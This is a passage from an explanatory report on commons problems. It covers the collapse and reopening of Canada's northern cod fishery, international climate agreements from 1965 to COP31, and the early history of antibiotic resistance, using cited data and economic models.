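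States also differ from players because they act through representatives. Milinski and Innocenti cite an earlier experiment in which people chose representatives who held back money and made other groups pay, and their groups gained most. Governments may face similar pressure from voters. If so, a mostly cooperative population could still produce an uncooperative state.

Industries are even harder to represent. In the 90% game, every player is better off if all pay their share than if nobody does. An oil company may be worse off if the world succeeds in cutting emissions, and it can spend money to change the rules or to persuade others that the danger isn't real. The standard climate game has no such player, so it can show that free-riding is enough to make a group fail, but not how much of a real failure free-riding causes.

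Some field evidence is consistent with the experiments. Studies that Milinski and Innocenti cite found that people in Britain who had lived through floods and heatwaves became more convinced of climate change but didn't change their behaviour, which fits the weak effect of interim losses in the laboratory. Village commons such as Törbel have survived for a long time, which fits the success of experimental groups that talked and set their own fines. Hauser and colleagues also found that, across 128 countries, more democratic countries had more sustainable energy policies. This supports their voting result much less strongly, because democracies differ from other countries in many ways and their votes don't bind anyone abroad.

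Other evidence is less encouraging for the method. In two studies that Martin and colleagues found, how much people contributed in a game did not reliably predict how much they gave to buy carbon credits in a separate task.

Countries facing climate change are closer to the groups that didn't know where the danger began, because the points at which ice sheets or ecosystems would change abruptly are uncertain. Governments named 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement and are going to pass it, but that is a limit they negotiated, and no sudden loss falls on every country the moment the world crosses it. Passing it is therefore weak evidence against the finding that groups stay on the safe side of a known threshold.

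## Why did northern cod collapse while a government was managing it?

In laboratory experiments, groups protected a shared pool when one vote bound every user. From 1977, the Canadian government could set binding rules for almost everyone who fished for northern cod. It set a catch limit every year, employed scientists to estimate the stock and could close the fishery, but the stock still collapsed within fifteen years.

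Emery's *The Northern Cod Crisis* (1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, reports that the catch averaged about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950, with no obvious decline in the stock. Most Newfoundland fishers worked close to shore and waited for cod to come in to feed. From the 1950s, powerful trawlers, many of them European, reached the deeper water where cod gather in dense shoals to spawn. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell steeply.

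This was close to the open-access fishery in Gordon's model. Canada controlled only a narrow coastal strip. Beyond it, the international commission responsible for the fishery set quotas too high to limit the catch. The northern cod quota for 1974 was 657,000 tonnes, but all the fleets together caught only 372,000.

### A recovery plan that seemed to work

On 1 January 1977, Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and its own boats soon replaced most of the foreign trawlers there. The fisheries department aimed to limit the catch to 16 to 20% of the catchable fish each year, so that the stock would grow and quotas could grow with it.

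The quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. In 1982, a government task force led by Michael Kirby projected that Canada's quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. It never came near that figure, but companies had already borrowed heavily to build boats and processing plants. Optimistic forecasts therefore did harm even before any quota was too high, because companies needed fish to repay their loans.

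The table gives catches and quotas from Emery in thousands of tonnes. The catches from 1989 onwards are provisional.

| Year | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Total catch | Quota |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1974 | 35 | 337 | 372 | 657 |
| 1978 | 81 | 57 | 138 | 135 |
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 | 230 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 251 | 266 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 269 | 266 |
| 1989 | 103 | 151 | 253 | 235 |
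| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 219 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 190 |

Between 1982 and 1986, the inshore catch fell by more than a third while the offshore catch rose by half. Inshore fishers concluded that trawlers were catching the cod before they could reach the coast. Their association commissioned the biologists' 1986 review, led by Derek Keats, and government scientists defended their figures against it. In 1987, an official task group on the inshore fishery produced an estimate about 50% higher than the one scientists reached two years later.

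The inshore catch was an ambiguous warning, however, because it recovered to 113,000 tonnes in 1990, two years before the closure. Fishers said they were using far more gear and bigger boats, which would explain how landings could recover while the stock didn't. Officials had some reason to distrust total landings as a measure of the stock, but the fishers mainly complained about how little they caught for their effort.

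### How good catches can hide a shrinking stock

Scientists can't count cod directly, so they estimate the size of each year's generation by adding up the fish that boats catch from it over time and allowing for natural deaths. This works well for generations that have already passed through the fishery, but for fish still in the sea, scientists have to adjust the estimate to match some other sign of abundance. For northern cod, they used catches by research vessels and the catch rates of commercial trawlers.

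Suppose 100,000 cod are spread evenly over 100 patches of sea, and a trawler catches ten an hour. The stock then halves, and the survivors gather in 50 patches, as densely as before. Skippers can find these patches, so they still catch ten an hour. If scientists assume that the catch rate is proportional to the stock, they will conclude that 100,000 cod remain. A quota of 16,000 fish, meant to take 16% of the stock, now takes 32%. The stock shrinks faster, but the catch rate may stay high until the last few dense patches are gone.

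A research vessel avoids this error by also fishing where there may be no cod. Half its hauls now come up empty, so its average catch halves along with the stock. But a research vessel makes far fewer hauls than a fleet, and its results can swing widely from year to year. If scientists gave both measures equal weight, they would estimate 75,000 cod, and a quota meant to take 16% of the cod would take 24%.

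Better equipment causes a similar error. If new nets and electronics make each boat 5% more effective at catching fish every year, the catch rate can stay level for ten years while the stock shrinks by almost 40%.

By late 1988, new methods and two more years of data had revealed the mistake. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), written by a government-appointed panel, reports that fishing had removed cod at no less than twice the planned rate since 1977. The plan had seemed to work because the stock still grew until about 1984, mostly because unusually large numbers of young fish happened to join it.

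Harris thought the scientists had been overconfident, and that their commitment to the plan made it easier to discount the inshore fishers' growing scepticism. Finlayson's sociology thesis, *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* (1991), is based partly on interviews with the scientists. It puts more of the blame on the department as an institution, whose habits could frustrate people trying to correct errors. Both wrote after the error had come to light. Harris acknowledged this, and added that the scientists had only short runs of data and had to work with misreported catches.

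Many fisheries scientists came to believe that a main lesson of the collapse was that catch rates can mislead. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* later re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone. It found that using commercial catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but it found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The department had also found the error more than three years before the fishery closed, which limits how much the error can explain.

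### Quotas above the advice

In January 1989, government scientists advised that meeting the target would require a quota of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's. In February, the fisheries minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes. The minister knowingly allowed more fishing than the target, aiming to limit job losses and keep the stock near its present size. Foreign fishing outside the Canadian zone helped bring the total catch to 253,000 tonnes, about twice what the scientists had advised.

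The Harris panel reported a year later that fishing mortality, the rate at which boats remove fish, was 0.45 or more. At 0.45, boats take roughly a third of the catchable fish in a year, and at 0.20 roughly a sixth. The panel urged the government to cut the rate to 0.30 at once and to 0.20 as soon as possible.

The government accepted most of the report but refused to cut the 1990 quota again, citing the hardship another cut would cause. It pointed out that the quota had already fallen by 25% since 1988. But a smaller quota doesn't ease the pressure on a stock that is shrinking faster than the quota. If boats take 25 of every 100 fish, and the stock then halves while the quota falls by a quarter, they take about 38% of what is left.

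Even the Harris panel saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. Two years later, scientists estimated that 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes of spawning fish remained, down from about 400,000 tonnes in 1988 and 1.6 million in the early 1960s. The minister had set a 1992 quota of 185,000 tonnes and cut it to 120,000 in February. In June, scientists at an international meeting concluded that meeting the target would mean a catch of 50,000 tonnes. On 2 July, the minister closed the fishery for two years and announced emergency payments for about 19,000 fishers and plant workers. The moratorium lasted 32 years, although small inshore fisheries operated in most of those years.

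Reported catches from 1989 to 1991 totalled 622,000 tonnes, 247,000 more than three years at the advised level of 125,000. The excess equalled about two-fifths of all the cod aged three or over that remained in 1992. The comparison is crude, because some of the extra fish caught would have died of other causes and the survivors would have grown and bred. It suggests that the extra fishing was large enough to matter, but not that restraint from 1989 would have prevented a collapse.

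### Fishing or cold water?

The sea off Newfoundland and Labrador had been getting colder since the mid-1980s. If cold water killed most of the cod, the high quotas were a smaller mistake than they appear.

In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman tested whether six Canadian cod populations had collapsed by 1993 because too few young fish had survived to join the stock, rather than because of overfishing. The generations that should have supplied most of the spawning fish at the time of the collapse were about as large as earlier ones, and the researchers would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. This is good evidence against a shortage of young fish, but it does not rule out that cold killed cod after they had joined the stock.

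Other research suggests that the environment did play a part. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, found that cod actually moved south in the early 1990s, rather than appearing to move because boats fished out one local population after another. The move could also have made overfishing worse if it concentrated the remaining cod where boats could easily find them.

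Evidence for another cause comes from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The department's model estimates that the natural death rate of cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At 2.5, more than nine in ten would die within a year even without fishing. The stock also kept shrinking until 1995, well after the closure. But natural deaths are hard to tell from unreported catches, and fishers had been misreporting catches and throwing fish back for years. The department links the wider collapse of the region's marine ecosystems to extreme cold and overfishing.

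The two explanations are compatible. Heavy fishing had already removed much of the spawning stock when conditions turned bad, which left less of a reserve. Owens reports in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* that researchers using five centuries of catch records found that the collapse was not inevitable, and that the fishery could still have been viable today with less short-term thinking decades earlier. A government can set quotas low enough to allow for a run of cold years.

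### What open access leaves unexplained

Canada controlled nearly all of the stock, but on average about 3 to 5% of the cod were outside its 200-mile limit, mainly on a part of the Grand Bank known as the Nose. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, an international body, banned fishing for northern cod there in 1986, but members could escape its rules by filing an objection, and European boats kept fishing. The cod there were therefore still close to an open-access resource. By Canadian estimates, foreign boats took about 49,000 tonnes in 1991, more than a quarter of that year's total catch.

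Canadian boats alone caught 242,000 tonnes in 1988, nearly twice what scientists advised for all boats the following year. Canada could have reduced the total catch to or near the advised level without anyone else's cooperation. A commons dilemma among fishers can't explain why it didn't, because the government could change the fishers' incentives.

A similar conflict inside Canada is part of the explanation. The federal government set quotas and licensed fishers, while the province of Newfoundland and Labrador licensed processing plants and helped fishers buy boats. A new plant brought jobs to one town, but the fish it needed came from a stock the whole fishery shared. Harris warned that everyone with a licence, a plant or a boat loan would expect enough fish to make their investment profitable, and that governments would feel pressure to provide that fish.

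About 31,000 jobs depended on northern cod, 90% of them in a province where many coastal towns had little other work. Most of the losses from cutting the catch would therefore fall on people who were easy to identify. They would lose income at once, while the benefit of a larger stock would come years later, if at all. Scientists were asking for these cuts just after admitting that their earlier estimates had been badly wrong, which gave a reluctant minister an argument for waiting.

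Until 1988, the department believed it was meeting its own target, so the overfishing was mainly due to bad estimates. From 1989, ministers chose higher quotas despite a warning from their own scientists, mainly to protect jobs. Better science in the 1980s would probably have helped, since a smaller, earlier quota cut would have eliminated fewer jobs, but ministers would still have been tempted to delay it.

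### Reopening the fishery

The Canadian government ended the moratorium on 26 June 2024 and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes, calling the decision historic (Government of Canada, 2024). Officials had recommended keeping a small fishery limited to 13,000 tonnes, as Dean-Simmons (2024) reported in *Canada's fisheries minister ignored staff cod advice, court documents reveal*. According to National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*, political advisers in the minister's office argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". The government said in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* that it weighed scientific advice along with stakeholders' views and social and economic factors.

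At the time, Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024) estimated that the stock was about 20% above its limit reference point, the size below which the department considers serious harm to be occurring, with a 22% chance that it was below that limit. The department had just revised the limit. Without that revision, the stock would still have been in the "critical zone" below it.

The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025, and the minister raised it to 59,000 in June 2026. The minister announced in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) that the stock was in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the moratorium began. The 2026 assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a plausible range from 423,000 to 696,000, and gives a 70% chance that the stock is in the healthy zone.

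The conservation group Oceana Canada disputes the label. Its *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) attributes the change largely to new benchmarks and denies that the amount of cod has increased meaningfully. The department's own assessment supports the point about benchmarks, since the department acknowledges there that the stock's status has tended to improve by more than the amount of fish would justify. Oceana Canada's claim about the amount of cod is weaker, because the same assessment estimates that the spawning stock grew by 60% between 2024 and 2026. That estimate is uncertain, since the 2025 survey was incomplete and the scientists left out recent fish-tagging data that conflicted with other evidence.

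With other fishing included, boats may now take more than 65,000 tonnes a year, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026). The department projects a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if boats take about 64,000 tonnes a year, compared with 36% at the 2025 level of removals and 21% with no fishing. The chance of the stock falling back into the critical zone is only about 5%.

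The margin for error is much wider than in 1989. The department puts the 2026 harvest at 12% of the stock, whereas boats were taking about a third of the catchable fish when Harris reported. But ministers have tripled the quota in two years in response to rising estimates, much as their predecessors raised it after 1977. The cod scientist George Rose complains in The Independent's *Politicizing science* that Canadian ministers still make political decisions about fisheries, whether or not the science supports them.

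### Cod and the world's other fisheries

Northern cod is an extreme case, but overfishing is common. In a 2025 review of 2,570 marine fish stocks, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization classed 35.5% as overfished. Its earlier assessments showed an increase from 10% in 1974 to 37.7% in 2021, but they covered fewer stocks and used a different method, so the lower figure in the 2025 review isn't evidence of a recovery.

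Some regions differ greatly from the world average. FAO found that about 93% of stocks in the northeast Pacific were fished sustainably, but only about 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Each figure is a share of stocks, not of fish, so a small stock counts as much as a huge one.

In 2020, the American fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn and colleagues assembled estimates of abundance and fishing pressure for stocks that scientists regularly assess, which supply about half the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the levels managers commonly aim for. In regions with less developed management, fishing pressure was on average three times as high and stocks were half as abundant.

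This is good evidence that overfishing can be reversed, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of management. Countries that manage fisheries intensively also tend to be richer, and can more easily support fishers who have to stop work. Assessing a stock also doesn't guarantee that it will be protected. Scientists surveyed northern cod and the government set annual quotas throughout the 1980s, but when the scientists finally recommended halving the catch, the government cut the quota by 12%.

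## What did sixty years of climate warnings change, and what did they not?

Warnings about carbon dioxide had to persuade many governments at once, because nobody can halt emissions worldwide with one order, the way a Canadian minister could close the cod fishery.

The scientists who advised President Johnson in 1965 expected the air to hold about 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000, enough to cause marked changes in climate. The only remedy they discussed was spreading particles over the oceans to reflect more sunlight back into space. They didn't suggest burning less coal or oil. In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

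In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee he was 99% sure that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Later that year, two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research for governments. In 1992, governments signed a UN climate convention that committed them to preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Rich countries set a non-binding aim of bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000.

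| Year | Event | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | Fossil emissions that year (billion tonnes) | Fossil emissions from then until the end of 2025 (billion tonnes) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1965 | Report to President Johnson | 320 | 11 | 1,500 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 337 | 20 | 1,300 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony, IPCC founded | 352 | 22 | 1,100 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | 357 | 23 | 1,000 |
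| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 364 | 24 | 900 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 401 | 35 | 370 |
| 2026 | COP31 climate conference | 428 | 38 | – |

The concentrations up to 2015 are annual averages from the US agency NOAA's observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The 2026 figures are projections. Emissions are rounded from the series in the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) and its other editions. The last column is a rough sum of the annual figures.

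About four-fifths of the carbon dioxide that people have released from fossil fuels came after the 1965 report, and more than half came after the 1992 convention. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is now rising about twice as fast as it did between 1965 and 1979.

Fossil emissions grew by about 4% a year between 1965 and 1979, but by only about 1% a year over the next eighteen years. Climate warnings had little to do with that slowdown. Oil prices more than doubled around 1979, and the Soviet bloc's heavy industry collapsed after 1989.

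### How accurate the warnings were

The 1965 forecast that carbon dioxide would rise 25% by 2000 was too high. The actual increase was about 16%, according to the State of Hawaii's *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Measurements at Mauna Loa*. Temperature forecasts were more accurate. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it within the margin of error, four were too warm, and three were too cool.

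A modeller has to guess how much greenhouse gas people will emit and calculate how much warming it will cause. Only the calculation tests the climate science. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences.

When judged by how much warming they predicted per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened. Suppose a model predicts 1°C of warming from two units of forcing, but lower emissions add only 1.4 units and the planet warms by 0.7°C. The forecast was 0.3°C too high, but the model was right that each unit causes half a degree. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 overestimated later warming by about half, largely because he expected more methane and more of the gases that governments later phased out to protect the ozone layer.

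These results cover only the global average temperature. They don't show that scientists could foresee local droughts or the cost of the damage, which would have mattered more to a minister considering a fuel tax. No one in 1988 could have known how accurate the forecasts would turn out to be, either. But even the low end of Charney's range was 1.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so doubt about the exact figure was no reason to expect the problem to go away. Scientists at the oil company Exxon privately made forecasts that were about as accurate.

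### Kyoto's binding limits

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding limits on the emissions of 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no limits. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus another 30%, in the next period.

That penalty had little effect on a country that refused a limit for the next period. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, let its emissions rise far above its limit, and announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Japan and Russia remained members but took no new targets after 2012. Kyoto, like the partial vote in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, didn't bind everyone, and most of the growth in the world's emissions fell outside its limits.

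All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied, although nine of them needed credits for cuts made elsewhere. Their compliance is less impressive than it sounds, because factory closures since 1990 had already put Russia and Ukraine far below their limits when they signed.

A better test compares countries that had Kyoto targets with similar countries that didn't. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that the targets cut domestic emissions by about 7%. But the countries with targets also imported more goods whose production caused emissions abroad. Their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making everything a country consumes, did not fall. If these estimates are right, Kyoto mainly moved emissions to other countries. Worldwide, fossil emissions rose by more than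 40% between 1997 and 2012.

### Paris's voluntary pledges

The Paris negotiators gave up binding limits to include everyone. Each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years, which is supposed to go further than the last. Countries report their emissions and meet every five years to review their collective progress. They are legally required to make pledges but not to achieve them, and there is no penalty for falling short.

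This design could work well if climate change were an assurance game, but it gives a government that prefers to free-ride little reason to change, apart from its reputation. Nearly every country joined, but many have been slow to submit new pledges. According to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025), only 60 countries, with 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced 2035 targets by September 2025, and none of the G20 members among them had strengthened its 2030 target.

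Each year, UNEP estimates how much warming to expect by 2100. The table combines the comparison in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) with the 2026 figures that Mail & Guardian reported.

| UNEP report | Warming if current policies continue | Warming if countries fulfil their pledges |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The outlook under current policies has improved since the Paris Agreement, but not in the past year. The outlook under the pledges got worse. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) reports that UNEP attributes this to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions, and found that the latest pledges made a negligible difference. If countries also met their longer-term net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C.

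Warming could exceed any of these figures. UNEP estimates a 66% chance that the pledges will keep warming to 2.6°C, which leaves about a one in three chance of more.

UNEP said in 2025 that the Paris Agreement had played a key role in lowering projected warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). That is plausible, since many national targets and laws followed the agreement. But solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in the decade after it was adopted, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop.

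### What happened at COP31

The members of the climate convention meet every year and adopt decisions by consensus, so a few countries can block a text that most want. In Dubai in 2023, they agreed to move away from fossil fuels, but in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, they couldn't agree to reaffirm this.

The Turkish and Australian organisers of COP31 proposed a closing statement called the Antalya pact. The last draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but didn't mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it.

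Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the "Antalya pact" at COP31. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament Research, 2026) blames a small group of countries for blocking any wording on fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out, and reports that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak provisions on finance. In *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (Hürriyet Daily News), sources in the Turkish presidency say that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

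The conference agreed on 36 other items. About 80 countries also signed a separate pledge that electricity would supply 35% of the energy consumers use by 2035 (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). The pact's collapse did not cancel any national pledges, so it is weak evidence about future emissions. It is stronger evidence that consensus among nearly 200 countries is a poor way to set fossil fuel policy.

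### Who made solar power cheap?

Since the Paris Agreement, the world's renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar capacity seven times as fast, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Falling costs are the main reason. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023. Onshore wind power became about 70% cheaper, and lithium-ion battery prices fell about as steeply as the cost of solar power.

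Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, a 90% fall in price takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in total production. Somebody had to buy panels while they were still expensive, and governments paid for much of this. For example, a German law from 2000 guaranteed solar panel owners a high fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese companies then built huge factories to meet the demand, with help from state banks and local governments.

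In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied why solar panels became about 97% cheaper between 1980 and 2012. They attributed about 60% of the fall to private research, larger factories and learning through production, all of which growing markets encourage. Publicly funded research accounted for much of the rest. They concluded that policy had played a central part because it had created much of the market for panels.

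But not all of that policy was a response to climate warnings. The US government paid for solar research in the 1970s mainly because it feared oil shortages. Lithium-ion batteries first became cheaper because people bought camcorders, phones and laptops, and subsidies for electric cars came later. Climate policy probably made solar power cheap many years sooner, but consumer electronics did more than climate policy to make batteries cheap.

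Policy also cuts emissions more directly, through measures such as carbon prices and efficiency standards. In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared 133 countries and estimated that climate laws had lowered global carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, about a seventh of the total. The true effect may be smaller, because countries that pass such laws may have been heading for lower emissions anyway.

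The United States government repealed climate policies after clean power had become cheap. UNEP now expects American emissions in 2030 to be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than they would have been under the previous administration's policies, or roughly 15% of the country's current emissions, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). This projection suggests that policy is still needed even when clean power is cheap.

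Cheap solar power also helps only where electricity can replace fuel. Electricity supplies about a fifth of the energy consumers use, and cleaner power stations do not reduce emissions from cattle or deforestation.

### Failed, or late but bending?

Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) attributes the coming breach of 1.5°C to governments' repeated failure to cut emissions. Much of the record supports this. Annual fossil emissions are about 70% higher than when governments signed the 1992 climate convention. Carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, and at the current rate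 it will do so in less than four years.

Bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, even if emissions fell as fast as UNEP thinks possible. Planting forests already removes a substantial amount, but the Global Carbon Project estimates that newer methods remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

The case that climate action came late but is having an effect rests on the slowing growth of emissions. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré says in Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) that 35 countries have cut emissions while their economies grew, twice as many as ten years earlier. China, the largest emitter, will probably emit slightly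 less fossil carbon dioxide in 2026 than in 2025.

The 0.3% figure makes progress on fossil fuels look better than it is because it includes emissions from land use, which averaged 21% less than in the decade before and are harder to estimate. Fossil emissions alone grew by 0.9% a year, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). That is still less than half the rate between Kyoto and Paris.

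The expected 0.4% fall in fossil emissions in 2026 is also weak evidence of a turning point. Emissions fell in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998, 2009 and 2020, and rose again each time, according to Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026). Le Quéré expects a rebound when oil supplies recover from the Iran conflict. India's emissions are growing by 4.4%, and global emissions from coal are still rising.

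The growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles offers better grounds for optimism, because it doesn't depend on a war. Carbon Brief reports that this growth now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. If demand keeps rising at the same pace, the offset must grow by half to keep emissions level. Solar power has exceeded forecasts by much more than that, so a lasting peak in emissions within a few years is realistic, though far from certain.

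Growth in emissions has slowed a great deal, partly because of policy, but emissions haven't yet begun a lasting decline. Even if they peaked, warming would continue. At UNEP's rate of about 0.1°C every five years, fifty years of level emissions would add about another 1°C.

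## Why is antibiotic resistance still badly managed eighty years after the first warning?

Solar power can replace coal, but doctors have no general substitute for antibiotics. They have to keep using drugs that become less effective with use, so a good policy has to distinguish the uses worth this loss from those that aren't.

About one bacterium in a million is naturally resistant to a given antibiotic, according to *Economics of Antibiotic Resistance* (Laxminarayan and Brown, 2000). Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, a thousand of them resistant, and a course of treatment kills 99.9% of the rest. About a million susceptible bacteria survive, so one survivor in a thousand is now resistant. If the bacteria grow back in the same proportions and the patient takes a second course, half the survivors will be resistant.

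Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species of bacteria. Medical treatment causes resistance mostly in bacteria that patients carry harmlessly, not in the ones making them ill, as Jamrozik and Heriot (2022) explain in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*. These resistant bacteria may later cause an infection in the same patient or in someone else.

Laxminarayan (2001) points out that doctors understandably think of the patient's benefit, not the risk to society. Suppose a course of antibiotics costs society £10 in lost effectiveness. The doctor should prescribe it to a patient with pneumonia if it is worth £100 to them, but not to a patient who probably has a virus if it is worth only £5. The second patient would still gain £5 and bear little of the £10, so a doctor thinking only of the patient has reason to prescribe it.

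Farmers face the same incentive. For decades, many added low doses of antibiotics to feed because the drugs made animals grow slightly faster. The farmers kept the extra profit, while resistant bacteria could spread from their animals to people.

### Effectiveness as a stock

Laxminarayan and Brown treat a drug's effectiveness as a stock that people use up, like ore in a mine. Their basic equation is:

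dw/dt = −f × w × (1 − w)

Here w is the share of infections the drug can still cure, f is the share of infected patients who receive it, and dw/dt is how fast w changes. The drug loses effectiveness slowly while resistant infections are rare, fastest when half of infections are resistant, and slowly again when nearly all are.

Suppose that 1% of infections are resistant at first, and that doctors use the drug enough to halve the ratio of susceptible to resistant infections every year.

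| Year | Susceptible infections for each resistant one | Infections the drug can cure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99 | 99% |
| 3 | 12 | 93% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 12 | 0.02 | 2% |

After three years, the drug still works so well that few doctors would see a reason to prescribe it less. Over the next three years, it loses a third of its effectiveness. If doctors treated half as many patients with it, each stage would take six years instead of three.

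Every treatment therefore has a "user cost", the value of the future cures it uses up. It also protects other people, because patients who recover stop infecting them. The best policy in the model takes both effects into account.

Laxminarayan and Brown suggest a tax to make users take the user cost into account. This would be a Pigouvian tax, one equal to the harm an activity does to others. In the example above, a £10 tax would deter the patient with a virus but not the one with pneumonia. However, it would also deter a patient with pneumonia who doesn't have £10.

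Resistant bacteria often survive less well than others when nobody is using the drug, and the researchers found signs of this in twelve years of data from a Seattle hospital. A drug can therefore regain its effectiveness if doctors stop prescribing it for a time, but this takes much longer than the original loss. In the model, however, lost effectiveness never returns.

The model also describes a single closed hospital, where an administrator can decide which drugs to stock and so has good reason to keep them effective. Laxminarayan and Brown consider antibiotic effectiveness to be closer to an open-access resource outside hospitals. There, as in Gordon's fishery, people who use less can't be sure that what they preserve will last.

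### Early warnings and a stream of new drugs

Scientists knew about resistance before they treated anyone with penicillin. In 1940, two members of the Oxford team developing the drug reported that some bacteria made an enzyme that destroyed it, as Hunt and Kates (2024) recount in *A Brief History of Antimicrobial Resistance*.

In 1945, Fleming warned against using too little penicillin. He said that a thoughtless user who bred resistant bacteria was "morally responsible" for the death of anyone those bacteria later killed. Britain responded in 1947 with a law that restricted penicillin to patients with a prescription.

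But Fleming had identified only a small part of the problem, and a prompt response can achieve little if the warning is wrong about the main cause. His warning encouraged doctors to prescribe larger doses and longer courses, and Jamrozik and Heriot say that longer courses tend to increase resistance among bacteria the treatment isn't targeting.

Hospital doctors soon had better evidence. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcal infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. In Boston, the physician Maxwell Finland spent much of the 1950s campaigning against careless prescribing. Barber's hospital restricted antibiotic use in the late 1950s, and she reported in 1960 that resistance there had fallen.

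Few hospitals were as strict, partly because new drugs kept arriving. Methicillin, which worked against penicillin-resistant staphylococci, came into use around 1960, and researchers reported resistance to it within about a year. But for some time afterwards, companies generally introduced new drugs fast enough to make up for growing resistance. During that period, restricting antibiotic use seemed to have a drawback and no obvious benefit.

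### Forty-eight years of growth promoters

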